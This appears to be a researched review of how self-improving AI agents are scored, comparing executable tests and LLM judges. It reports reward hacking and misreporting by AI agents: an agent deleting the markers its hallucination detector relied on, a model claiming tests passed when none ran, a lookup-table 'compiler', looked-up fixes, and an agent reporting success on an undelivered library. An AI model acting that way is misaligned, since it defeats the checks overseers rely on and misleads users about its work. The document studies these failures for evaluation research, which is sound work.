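# Executable tests and LLM judges in self-improving agents, and the separation of generator from evaluator

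## What is a self-improving agent, and why does it need a score?

A self-improving agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that proposes changes to its own weights, prompts, memory or code and keeps the changes that score higher. The score can come from a program that runs the agent's work, such as a test suite or a timer, or from a language model that grades the work. The score determines which changes the agent keeps, and therefore what it becomes after many rounds. Research on these systems therefore examines the scoring as much as the agent, including what a given kind of score measures and whether the agent can raise it without doing the task better.

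In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that did this. They built a system in which a coding agent rewrites its own source code over many generations. In one experiment, they set it to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model inside the agent. When its input grew very long, the model tended to write out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without running the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, when no test had run.

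To measure the fault, the researchers had the agent's code write special markers into its log whenever a tool really ran. A checking program searched the model's own prose for these markers, since any found there had to be imitations. Each version of the agent worked on three programming tasks and could score up to 2 points. A log with no invented tool use earned the first point, and only then could the agent earn the second, for using tools in every call to the model.

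Over the 150-iteration run, version 96 scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved how tool calls were recorded, then tried various fixes, such as deleting a tool call from the text when no tool had run. Version 114 reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications, but it hadn't fixed the fault. It had removed the code that wrote the markers the detector looked for, despite an instruction to leave the markers alone. The edit looks like routine tidying that replaced text markers with a structured record. It could succeed without any intent to deceive because it raised the score.

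Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agent while it modified itself. This helped, since they saw this kind of trick more often when the code was visible. But the checker relied on a log that the agent's own code wrote, so the agent could still change the result by changing what it logged.

### The model, the harness and the agent

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Its weights, the numbers set by training, determine what it produces. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) points out that a model by itself has no memory between calls and can only request the use of a tool. Other software has to run the command, pass the result back to the model and decide when to stop. That software, together with the instructions and tool descriptions the model receives, is the harness, which some researchers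 call the scaffold. An agent is a model plus its harness.

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the harness. The harness consists of prompts, memory, tools, and control logic such as routing and safety constraints. They define self-improvement as a lasting change to θ or Σ that draws on signals from the agent's own activity. A conversation that grows longer as the agent works does not count, because it disappears when the task ends.

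### The loop and what it can change

The basic loop is to propose a change, score the result, and then keep or discard the change. It can act on three things.

Training changes the model's weights. A program called a trainer runs the agent through many tasks, scores each run and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Training is slow and expensive, and it affects everything the model does.

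A loop can instead edit persistent text or code without changing the weights: the prompt, the stored memory, the tools, or the whole harness. These edits take fewer resources than changing the weights and are easier to undo, and a person can read them. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop in which an agent proposes a rewrite of a research agent's code, and the system keeps the rewrite only if it does better on hidden data.

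The loop can also select among outputs, with the agent producing several answers to one problem and submitting the best. This does not change the agent, so it is not self-improvement by Ren and colleagues' definition, but it depends on a score in the same way. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time and makes four independent attempts. The chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. Choosing among the four at random would still be right only half the time, so raising the success rate from 50% to 94% requires an evaluator that can recognize the correct attempt. Self-improving agents can also use selection. Some of the agents that evolved in the Darwin Gödel Machine made several attempts at a task and had a model choose among them.

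A self-improving agent needs a score because a language model can suggest changes to the agent indefinitely, and many of them will be useless or harmful. An early example of this need is EURISKO, a 1980s program that generated and modified its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues, following a 1987 criticism, note that its success depended heavily on its user, who acted as the evaluator by interpreting the output and pruning unproductive rules by hand.

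The score a self-improving agent needs does not have to come from a benchmark. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) presents a loop that uses no benchmark results. The system proposes several modified agents in parallel, discards those that fail a pass-or-fail check, and combines what it learns from the rest into one new version. It adopts that version only if it passes another check, and otherwise keeps the old agent. The loop therefore still has a gate, meaning a condition that every change must meet, and the gate's pass-or-fail result is a score with two values.

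In their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. However, they find that the evidence does not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement. They count the quality of feedback and independent validation among the central constraints.

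### Basic terms

Suppose an agent has the task of making a slow program run faster.

- The generator is the part of the system that produces the work or proposes the change. Here it is the agent that rewrites the program.
- The evaluator is whatever assigns the score or verdict, whether a program, a model or a person. Here it might be a script that times the new version.
- An executable test is a check that runs something and whose result follows from fixed code. Example: a script runs the old and new versions on a thousand inputs and compares their outputs.
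- An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) with the job of grading a model's work, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. Example: a model reads the new code and gives it 7 out of 10 for clarity.
- The proxy score is the measured number that the loop tries to raise. Example: the running time on those thousand inputs.
- True quality is how well the work does what was wanted, as far as independent evidence can show it. Example: speed and correctness on the inputs that users will actually supply.
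- Reward hacking is raising the proxy score by a route that does not raise true quality. Example: the agent stores the answers to the thousand inputs and looks them up.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also distinguishes the transcript, which is the record of what an agent said and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying that it has booked the flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. An LLM judge that sees only the transcript can take the statement at face value, but a program that queries the database would find that the reservation is missing. A program can also check the wrong thing. The detector that version 114 defeated was ordinary code, but it examined a record that the agent controlled.

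The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Zhang and colleagues cite Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A score may track quality closely until someone tries to raise it. When a loop keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates, a candidate whose score overstates its quality has an advantage over an equally good one whose score is accurate. The search therefore tends to collect the evaluator's mistakes along with real improvements.

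An early version of *SpecBench* (2026) measured how often this happens. It analyzed thousands of runs in which agents repeatedly optimized code against visible tests, and compared the results with performance on hidden tests. On KernelBench, where the task is to speed up code for graphics processors, 73.8% of the optimizations raised the visible score without any gain on the hidden tests. On the algorithm problems of ALE-Bench, 46.8% did. These figures probably include a good deal of plain overfitting, in which a solution happens to suit the visible cases, as well as tricks like that of version 114, but in both cases the higher score doesn't reflect a better program.

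### From proof to benchmark

The strictest evaluator anyone has proposed for a self-improving system is a mathematical proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a theoretical machine that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. It also holds a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known of its environment, and a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect from the present until the end of its life:

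u = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) ]

The searcher generates pairs, each with a candidate rewrite and an attempted proof. It stops when it has a proof that running the rewrite now yields higher utility than keeping the current code and continuing to search, which might find a better rewrite later. The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher itself.

This machine could not accidentally do what version 114 did, because it never adopts a rewrite on the basis of a measurement. But it has two serious limits. First, Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because it lacks the time. Second, the proof covers only the utility function as written. If that function leaves out something its author cares about, a rewrite can be provably useful by that function and still be one the author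 doesn't want.

In practice, nobody can prove that a change to an agent built on a language model will improve it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding a seemingly useful testing tool to a coding agent. A tool suited to one setup may confuse the agent in another, and nobody can prove in advance which will happen. Their Darwin Gödel Machine therefore replaces the proof with an experiment. It makes the change and scores the new agent on a benchmark. This assumes, as they state, that an agent with a higher benchmark score is better at coding and therefore better at modifying code, including its own.

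The main experiment began with one simple agent, a frozen model with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Every working version goes into an archive, and each cycle begins by drawing a parent from it. The chance of being drawn is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With three working children its weight falls to 0.125, and a childless agent that solves only a fifth of its tasks gets about 0.05. Weak agents thus keep a small chance, since an unpromising version sometimes leads to a good one later.

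The parent examines the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes one new feature and implements it in its own code. Version 24, for instance, gained an editing tool that replaces one exact passage of text instead of overwriting the whole file, as the earlier tool did. The new agent then attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest candidates attempt 200 in total. The system discards agents that can no longer edit code, which was almost half of them. The rest join the archive, even if they score lower than their parents, so whether the system keeps or discards a change depends partly on probability.

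The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent sees the code and a description of the problem, and must produce a fix. Hidden tests then check that the fix works and breaks nothing else. After 80 iterations and about two weeks, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50%. The model's weights never changed, so the whole gain came from the harness. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages that had played no part in the selection, against 14.2% for the original agent. This is good evidence that the agent really improved, through the same kind of loop that produced version 114.

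The 50% result is from 2025. By September 2026, the top score in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* ranking was 97%, from a model in a minimal harness with a single tool, and Vals AI had stopped running the benchmark on new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had already given reasons to distrust further gains, including flawed tests and models whose training data contained solutions.

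The builder of such a loop has to choose what kind of evaluator to use. Executable tests suit tasks whose results a program can check, LLM judges can grade work that has no such check, and many tasks call for both. The evaluator can also change over time. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), by Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, evaluators evolve along with the agents they grade.

The builder also has to decide how strictly to separate the evaluator from the generator. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes a self-improving coding agent that runs in an isolated environment, can write only to certain files, and has its changes rejected if they touch the benchmark or harness code. These precautions protect the evaluator's code, but they might not have stopped version 114, which left the checking functions alone and changed only how it logged its own work.

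## What does an executable test establish, and what does it miss?

An executable test establishes that a fixed check gave a certain result when a computer ran it. How much the result reveals about true quality depends on the check. The main kinds of check, from strongest to weakest, are proof checkers, numerical objectives, unit tests and checks of an environment's final state.

### What a pass guarantees

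A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. Lean is a widely used example. If the checker is sound, a pass guarantees that the theorem holds as written for every case it covers, even if there are infinitely many. It doesn't guarantee that the formal statement matches what its author meant, so a person still has to read the statement, though not the proof.

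OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a result of this kind. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down. OpenAI's system proved that it can, by showing that a fluid that starts at rest can reach unbounded speeds in a finite time under a smooth outside force. The official prize problem lists four statements, any one of which settles it, and the Lean proof establishes the two labeled C and D. The proof does not cover flows without an outside force.

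A numerical objective returns a number to raise or lower, such as a program's running time or a model's loss (a measure of its prediction error). The number describes performance on particular inputs and, for running time, on a particular machine, so it is weak evidence about other inputs. Some numerical objectives give much stronger evidence. For example, a program can confirm exactly that a method for multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers) gives the right product, then count the multiplications the method uses.

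A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected answer. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, call a patch (a proposed code change) plausible if it passes a given set of tests, and correct only if it meets the requirement on all the inputs it should handle. Passing unit tests shows only that a patch is plausible, and even this depends on the software that runs the tests. In one early set of repair experiments on PHP, a programming language, the patched version of PHP helped judge its own tests. More recently, an audit corrected errors in the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs, which changed the verdicts on 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified.

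A final-state check examines the environment after the agent has finished. For the flight-booking agent, this is a query to the airline's database. A pass guarantees that the reservation existed at that moment, but it doesn't show how the reservation got there or what else the agent changed, such as another passenger's seat. For tasks other than writing code, this is often the only practical check.

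### The case for executable tests

Anyone with the same code and data can repeat an executable test. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics, because anyone can run the Lean check. According to Quanta Magazine, the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Executable tests are also unaffected by persuasive wording. A confident comment above a faulty line of code doesn't change what the line does when it runs, although it may well influence a person or a model reading it.

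Running a program usually takes little compute, so a search can try many candidates. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, is the best-known example. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system keeps a population of programs, uses language models to vary them, and scores the results with automated evaluators. Each evaluator has a fixed time limit, so total scoring time grows only in proportion to the number of model calls.

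On matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 of 54 sizes and improved on it for 14, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 needed when Volker Strassen's 1969 method is applied twice. The saving grows with matrix size because a program can apply the method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix. For two N × N matrices, the work grows roughly as N^2.792 (log₄ 48 ≈ 2.792), compared with N^2.807 for Strassen's method. AlphaEvolve has also been applied to data-center scheduling, circuit design and the training of language models.

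In OpenAI's account, about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof after an 88-hour search. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the argument into Lean and checking it. This example shows only a proof checker confirming a finished result, whereas AlphaEvolve's evaluators guide the search at every step.

These successes come from fields where someone could write a good evaluator. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that complex biology, clinical medicine and social science often lack a cheap, clear and low-noise one. Even in mathematics, writing a score that rewards the right thing takes work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the unstated constraints they had to add before the system produced valid solutions.

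### Faulty code that passes

The developers who fixed the original problems in SWE-bench Verified also wrote its tests. They wrote them to check one fix, and had no reason to anticipate every wrong answer an agent might give. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task involved handing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail on a password stored as a number.

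To find more such cases, Yu and colleagues had a language model write harder tests. Some ran lines of code near the fix that earlier tests had not. To create others, the model first wrote wrong patches that passed every existing test, then wrote tests to catch them. The enlarged test suites rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the earlier tests, about 20%, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The new tests were too strict on 53 of the 500 tasks, and the researchers corrected them. Without those tasks, the new tests still reject 1,683 patches, about 15%, so overly strict tests on those tasks don't explain most of the fall.

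Tests that an agent writes for itself give even less assurance. *FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents extend software in stages. When a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, the code also passed the hidden tests for the new feature only 52.7% of the time. After a failed stage, the figure was 24.5%. Wu and colleagues suggest this is partly because an agent that misreads a task can build the same misreading into its code and its tests.

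Code that passes its tests can also fall short in ways the tests don't check. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them whether a person or a model wrote each one. METR also had them review human-written patches that the projects had already adopted, to account for inconsistent reviewing, and they approved only 68% of those. After METR adjusted for this, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would still not have been accepted. The maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

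Some patches were rejected over style and project conventions, and others because they broke different code or failed to solve the problem. METR doesn't treat this as a fixed limit on what agents can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. But the same maintainers also reviewed the human patches, so strict reviewing alone doesn't explain the gap.

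### Correct code that fails

Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular details of the original fix. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the task description, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description.

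OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, 59.4% of 138 is 82 flawed tasks, or at least 16% of the full 500. By September 2026, a model had scored 97%, which means it failed only about 15 tasks and must have passed most of the flawed ones. It likely did so from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible from their descriptions. In one, the model recalled in its reasoning that a parameter, which the tests required but the description didn't mention, had appeared in Django 4.1.

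OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in place of SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Its automated review flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks, and its human reviewers flagged 249. A separate audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Some of the flaws OpenAI found cause good work to be rejected and others let incomplete work pass, so there is no simple way to correct the scores.

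Stricter tests can reject more incorrect patches but also more correct ones. Wu and colleagues describe an audit that compared 877 passing patches with the developers' own fixes and found 260 that behaved differently on some input. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not judge the other 51 because the software's intended behavior was unclear. A test for such a case would still have to specify an expected result, even though the requirement does not.

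### Passing without doing the task

A test can be accurate about the final code without measuring the ability its designers had in mind. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, used an auditing model to examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro tasks. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where the agent had looked up the known fix, usually on the public web. When the project's history was hidden and internet access was restricted, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. This drop is much smaller than 63% of the original score, so the model could apparently solve many of these problems without looking up the fix, but the original score did not distinguish solving a problem from looking up its fix.

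*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) reports a different case, in which the tests were accurate but agents left out what they were supposed to build. The Microsoft researchers asked two coding agents, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library, meaning code that other programs can call. They scored each of 18 runs with 222 tests that operated the table in a web browser. Since a browser cannot display a library by itself, the tests ran on a small demo app that was supposed to use the library.

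In six runs, agents without access to the tests produced real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other 12 runs, the agents could run the tests and see which ones failed, but couldn't see the tests' code. Eleven of these libraries passed 221 or 222 tests. The twelfth agent never ran the tests, and its library passed 161. But in seven of the 12 runs, at least one of the four main functions, such as sorting or resizing, worked only because the agent had written it directly into the demonstration app, and the library's version was missing or unused. One agent delivered a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, and reported success.

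To confirm this, Ma and colleagues replaced the library's functions with versions that did nothing. All 29 resizing tests still passed in one run, while 12 of the 29 failed in another run where the app actually used the library. So a second executable test could detect what the first one missed, once someone thought to check which code was doing the resizing.

Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because the tests were fair and a correct library would have passed them all. In a broader sense, the runs with unused or missing library functions seem to qualify, since the score rose nearly to the maximum but the user did not get the complete reusable library they requested. The experiment covered only one task and two agents, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

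### SpecBench and the gap between visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (full version, May 2026) measures how much passing a set of tests can overstate the quality of a large program. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent must build a whole system from a written specification. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 lines for an operating-system kernel.

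The agent can see and run tests of single features. Hidden tests then combine those features. For a database, one visible test might check that it can join two tables, and another that it can group rows. A hidden test might require both in the same query. The specification already calls for such combinations, and the reference solution passes both sets of tests. The benchmark's main measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

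Δ = s_val − s_test

Here s_val is the share of visible tests that the program passes, and s_test is the share of hidden tests that it passes. A program that passes every visible test and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 40 percentage points.

Every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but hidden scores varied widely, and the gap between the two tended to be larger on larger tasks. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of more than 25,000. However, code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor predictor of the gap on any particular task.

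Stronger models had smaller gaps because they passed more of the hidden tests, but even the strongest still had a gap. The researchers also measured the gap at each step of three search methods that repeatedly revise a program and choose among versions. The typical gap never reached zero, and the largest gaps often grew as the search went on.

Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points on the C compiler task. More tests can show an agent what it has missed, but they don't help much if the agent cannot build a program that passes them all.

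### Is the gap gaming or unfinished work?

*SpecBench* treats any positive gap between the visible and hidden pass rates as reward hacking, but ordinary bugs can also produce one. Suppose each feature of a program works 95% of the time, each visible test checks one feature, and each hidden test combines five features that fail independently. The program would pass about 95% of the visible tests but only 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of the hidden ones, a gap of 18 points.

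The benchmark's results support this reading. When the researchers sorted the generated programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the features did not work together or the program missed unusual cases. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones because the agent had written separate code for each kind of query, with no shared record of the tables and columns.

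*SpecBench* also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and developed against a different, much larger set of tests. The compiler scored 97.8% on *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones. Nobody had optimized it against the visible tests, so gaming them cannot explain the 14.5-point gap. Most of its failures involved invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that defines the same variable twice, and the tests used during its development contained only valid programs.

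Some gaps do come from gaming. On the same C compiler task, an agent using OpenAI's Codex precomputed the correct outputs for the visible test programs and stored them in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" recognized each test program and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search selected the lookup table because it had the higher visible score.

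*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier workshop paper by the same research group at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, examined how this develops during a long search. The 73.8% and 46.8% rates of visible gains without hidden ones come from that paper. The agents worked on 43 pieces of graphics code, called kernels, from KernelBench and on 10 algorithm problems from ALE-Bench. A kernel's visible score measured its speed in isolation, and its hidden score measured the training speed of a full model that used it. The gap between the success rates on these two measures grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

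A real kernel speedup may have no measurable effect on training speed if the kernel does only a small part of the model's work, so some of this gap may not come from gaming or overfitting.

The researchers also had the model review its own search history for signs that it was exploiting the score. When a review had a 15% chance of following each step, the share of kernel tasks with only visible gains fell from 78.5% to 61.5%. A 10% or 20% chance brought no improvement. On the algorithm problems, reviewing every new best score raised the share from 44.1% to 64.8%. The reviews could influence what the agent tried next, but the visible score still determined which candidates it kept.

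## What can an LLM judge measure, and how does it err?

An LLM judge can assess qualities that no program can check, such as whether an essay is convincing, a research plan is promising or advice suits the person who asked for it. People can rate these qualities too, but *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that human ratings are often scarce for a new application and too slow to guide optimization.

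Judges can also add detail where a test exists. A final-state check shows whether a web agent completed its task, but not whether it kept clicking a disabled button. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2026) turns people's complaints about such behavior into criteria that a judge can apply to other runs.

### Forms of judging

The simplest judge scores one answer at a time. Its prompt contains the task, the answer and an instruction such as "grade this from 1 to 10", and a program reads the number from the judge's reply. This takes only one model call per answer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, warn that such a judge may miss small differences between answers, and that its scores may shift if the judge model changes.

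A pairwise judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Comparing every pair among n candidates takes n(n − 1)/2 calls, so 10 candidates need 45 calls and 100 need 4,950.

If the task has a known answer, including it in the judge's prompt as a reference helps. In 20 trials on math questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times, sometimes on problems it could solve by itself. Asking it to work out the answer before grading reduced the failures to 6, but it often copied the mistake from the answer it was grading. When it solved the problem in a separate call and then received its own solution as a reference, it failed only 3 times.

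A judge can also grade by rubric. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each paper's rubric is a tree that divides the goal into smaller and smaller requirements, ending in pass-or-fail items. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these items in total. The judge marks each item 1 or 0, and each branch receives the weighted average of the scores below it. For example, a branch with two items weighted 2 and 1 scores 0.67 if only the heavier one passes.

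Running the work gives a judge more evidence. PaperBench copies each submission to a clean machine and runs it, and the judge reads the log and the resulting files. This helps separate real results from numbers that the agent typed in beforehand. A judge can also be an agent that opens a finished program and clicks its buttons before giving a verdict. It then relies less on the other agent's account of the work, although a model still has to interpret what it sees.

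### Agreement with human graders

The early evidence for judges came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions for chatbots. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

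Some of this agreement would occur by chance. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges and found that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48.

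Chance alone can't explain the difference, though they attribute it to chance. If chance agreement is one third, as with three equally likely verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The 85% also excludes comparisons that humans called ties. Zheng and colleagues' 66%, which includes ties, gives a kappa of about 0.49, and their 63% agreement between humans gives about 0.45. So GPT-4 agreed with people only moderately, about as well as people agreed with each other.

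Judges differ much more on questions that have a correct answer. On JudgeBench, which labels answers by correctness, Norman and colleagues measured kappas from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B, an older open model, to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6.

On expert work, recent judges sometimes agree with experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores had an average correlation of 0.59 with theirs, compared with 0.57 between experts. The exception was soundness, where the experts also agreed least with each other.

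Results in medicine are mixed on whether LLM judges match physicians' labels as well as other physicians do. OpenAI's HealthBench uses rubrics to grade answers in medical conversations. Researchers often score its graders by F1, an accuracy measure that balances wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected items, where 1 is perfect. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that Gemma-4-31B reached an F1 of 0.698 against physicians' labels, while the physicians scored 0.672 against each other. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) found the reverse on a smaller set of 52 HealthBench cases, where the judges scored 0.667 to 0.674 and the physicians scored 0.728.

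PaperBench's LLM judge, running on OpenAI's o3-mini, scored an F1 of 0.83 against expert labels, while random guessing scored 0.49. The judge cost about $66 per submission, whereas an expert takes tens of hours to grade one.

In law, *LexRubric* (2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B agreed with experts on 79% of rubric items (kappa 0.59). *BenGER* (2026) tested whether a judge could replace a human reviewer of answers to German legal problems. GPT-5.4-mini passed the test on answers written by people but failed it on answers written by language models. The test used only one expert's grades as its standard, but the result is directly relevant to self-improving agents because their judges grade model-written work.

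LLM judges agree less with people when the criteria are a matter of taste. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five judges with three people. The judges reached 88% of the agreement that the people had with each other on a rubric with checkable criteria, but only 58% and 66% on two subjective rubrics.

Ryan and colleagues tested plain LLM judges on five tasks, including travel planning and code completion. They compared the judges' scores with users' ratings and choices using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. Judges running on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B scored between 0.03 and 0.33, though stronger models may do better. Criteria fitted to fewer than 100 pieces of human feedback improved most of the results, but on travel planning they lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.20 to −0.03.

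### Random and consistent error

When a judge grades the same item repeatedly, part of its error varies from one grading to the next and part stays the same. For an item of true quality q,

score = q + b + e

where b is the consistent error and e is the random error. Averaging many scores shrinks e toward zero but leaves b untouched.

Suppose answer A deserves a 6 and answer B a 5.5, but the judge always adds one point for B's confident tone, so B's scores average 6.5. If the random error in each score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, a single grading of each answer puts B ahead about 57% of the time. Averaging 100 gradings of each answer reduces the standard deviation to 0.2 but leaves the one-point bias, so the judge then wrongly puts B ahead about 96% of the time.

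Some LLM judges are highly repeatable but have a large, consistent error. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts on every repetition. But when it saw each pair of answers in both orders, it favored one position, choosing the answer there about 69% of the time.

Using several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time when they err independently, but still only 80% when they always err on the same items. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 between votes in juries made up of a single Qwen3 model, and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models.

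Different models can also share a mistake or a point of view. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 LLM judges graded 15 answers from a Thai bar-exam experiment. They agreed well where the rules specified how to grade. Where the rules didn't, the examiners split between two reasonable readings. Nearly all the judges adopted the majority's reading, so their grades alone would not have shown the disagreement.

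### Order, length and style

In 2023, an LLM judge's verdict could depend on the order of the two answers it compared. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order within pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 only 24%. They proposed judging each pair twice, once in each order, and counting a win only if both verdicts agreed, which doubles the number of judge calls.

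The order of the answers affects newer judges much less. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that five LLM judges from 2026 hardly ever changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. But *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that MiniMax-M2.7 reversed 14.7% of its verdicts, so asking in both orders remains a useful check.

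Judges' bias toward longer answers has also shrunk. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded each one by repeating its items in other words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 8.7% of the time. In 2026, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.011) between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. But they used a single pairwise prompt with the models' reasoning switched off, and a low correlation on ordinary answers doesn't show what happens when an agent pads its work on purpose. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested deliberate padding and found a verbosity bias of about 0.13 even for the stronger MiniMax judges, compared with 0.547 for a very small Qwen model.

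Style can raise an LLM judge's score even when substance changes little. Zheng and colleagues trained the LLaMA-7B model on about 3,000 selected conversations. Its MT-Bench score, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. But its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3, so it had learned few new facts. Some of the MT-Bench gain was probably real, since a model that hasn't been trained on conversations often answers questions clumsily.

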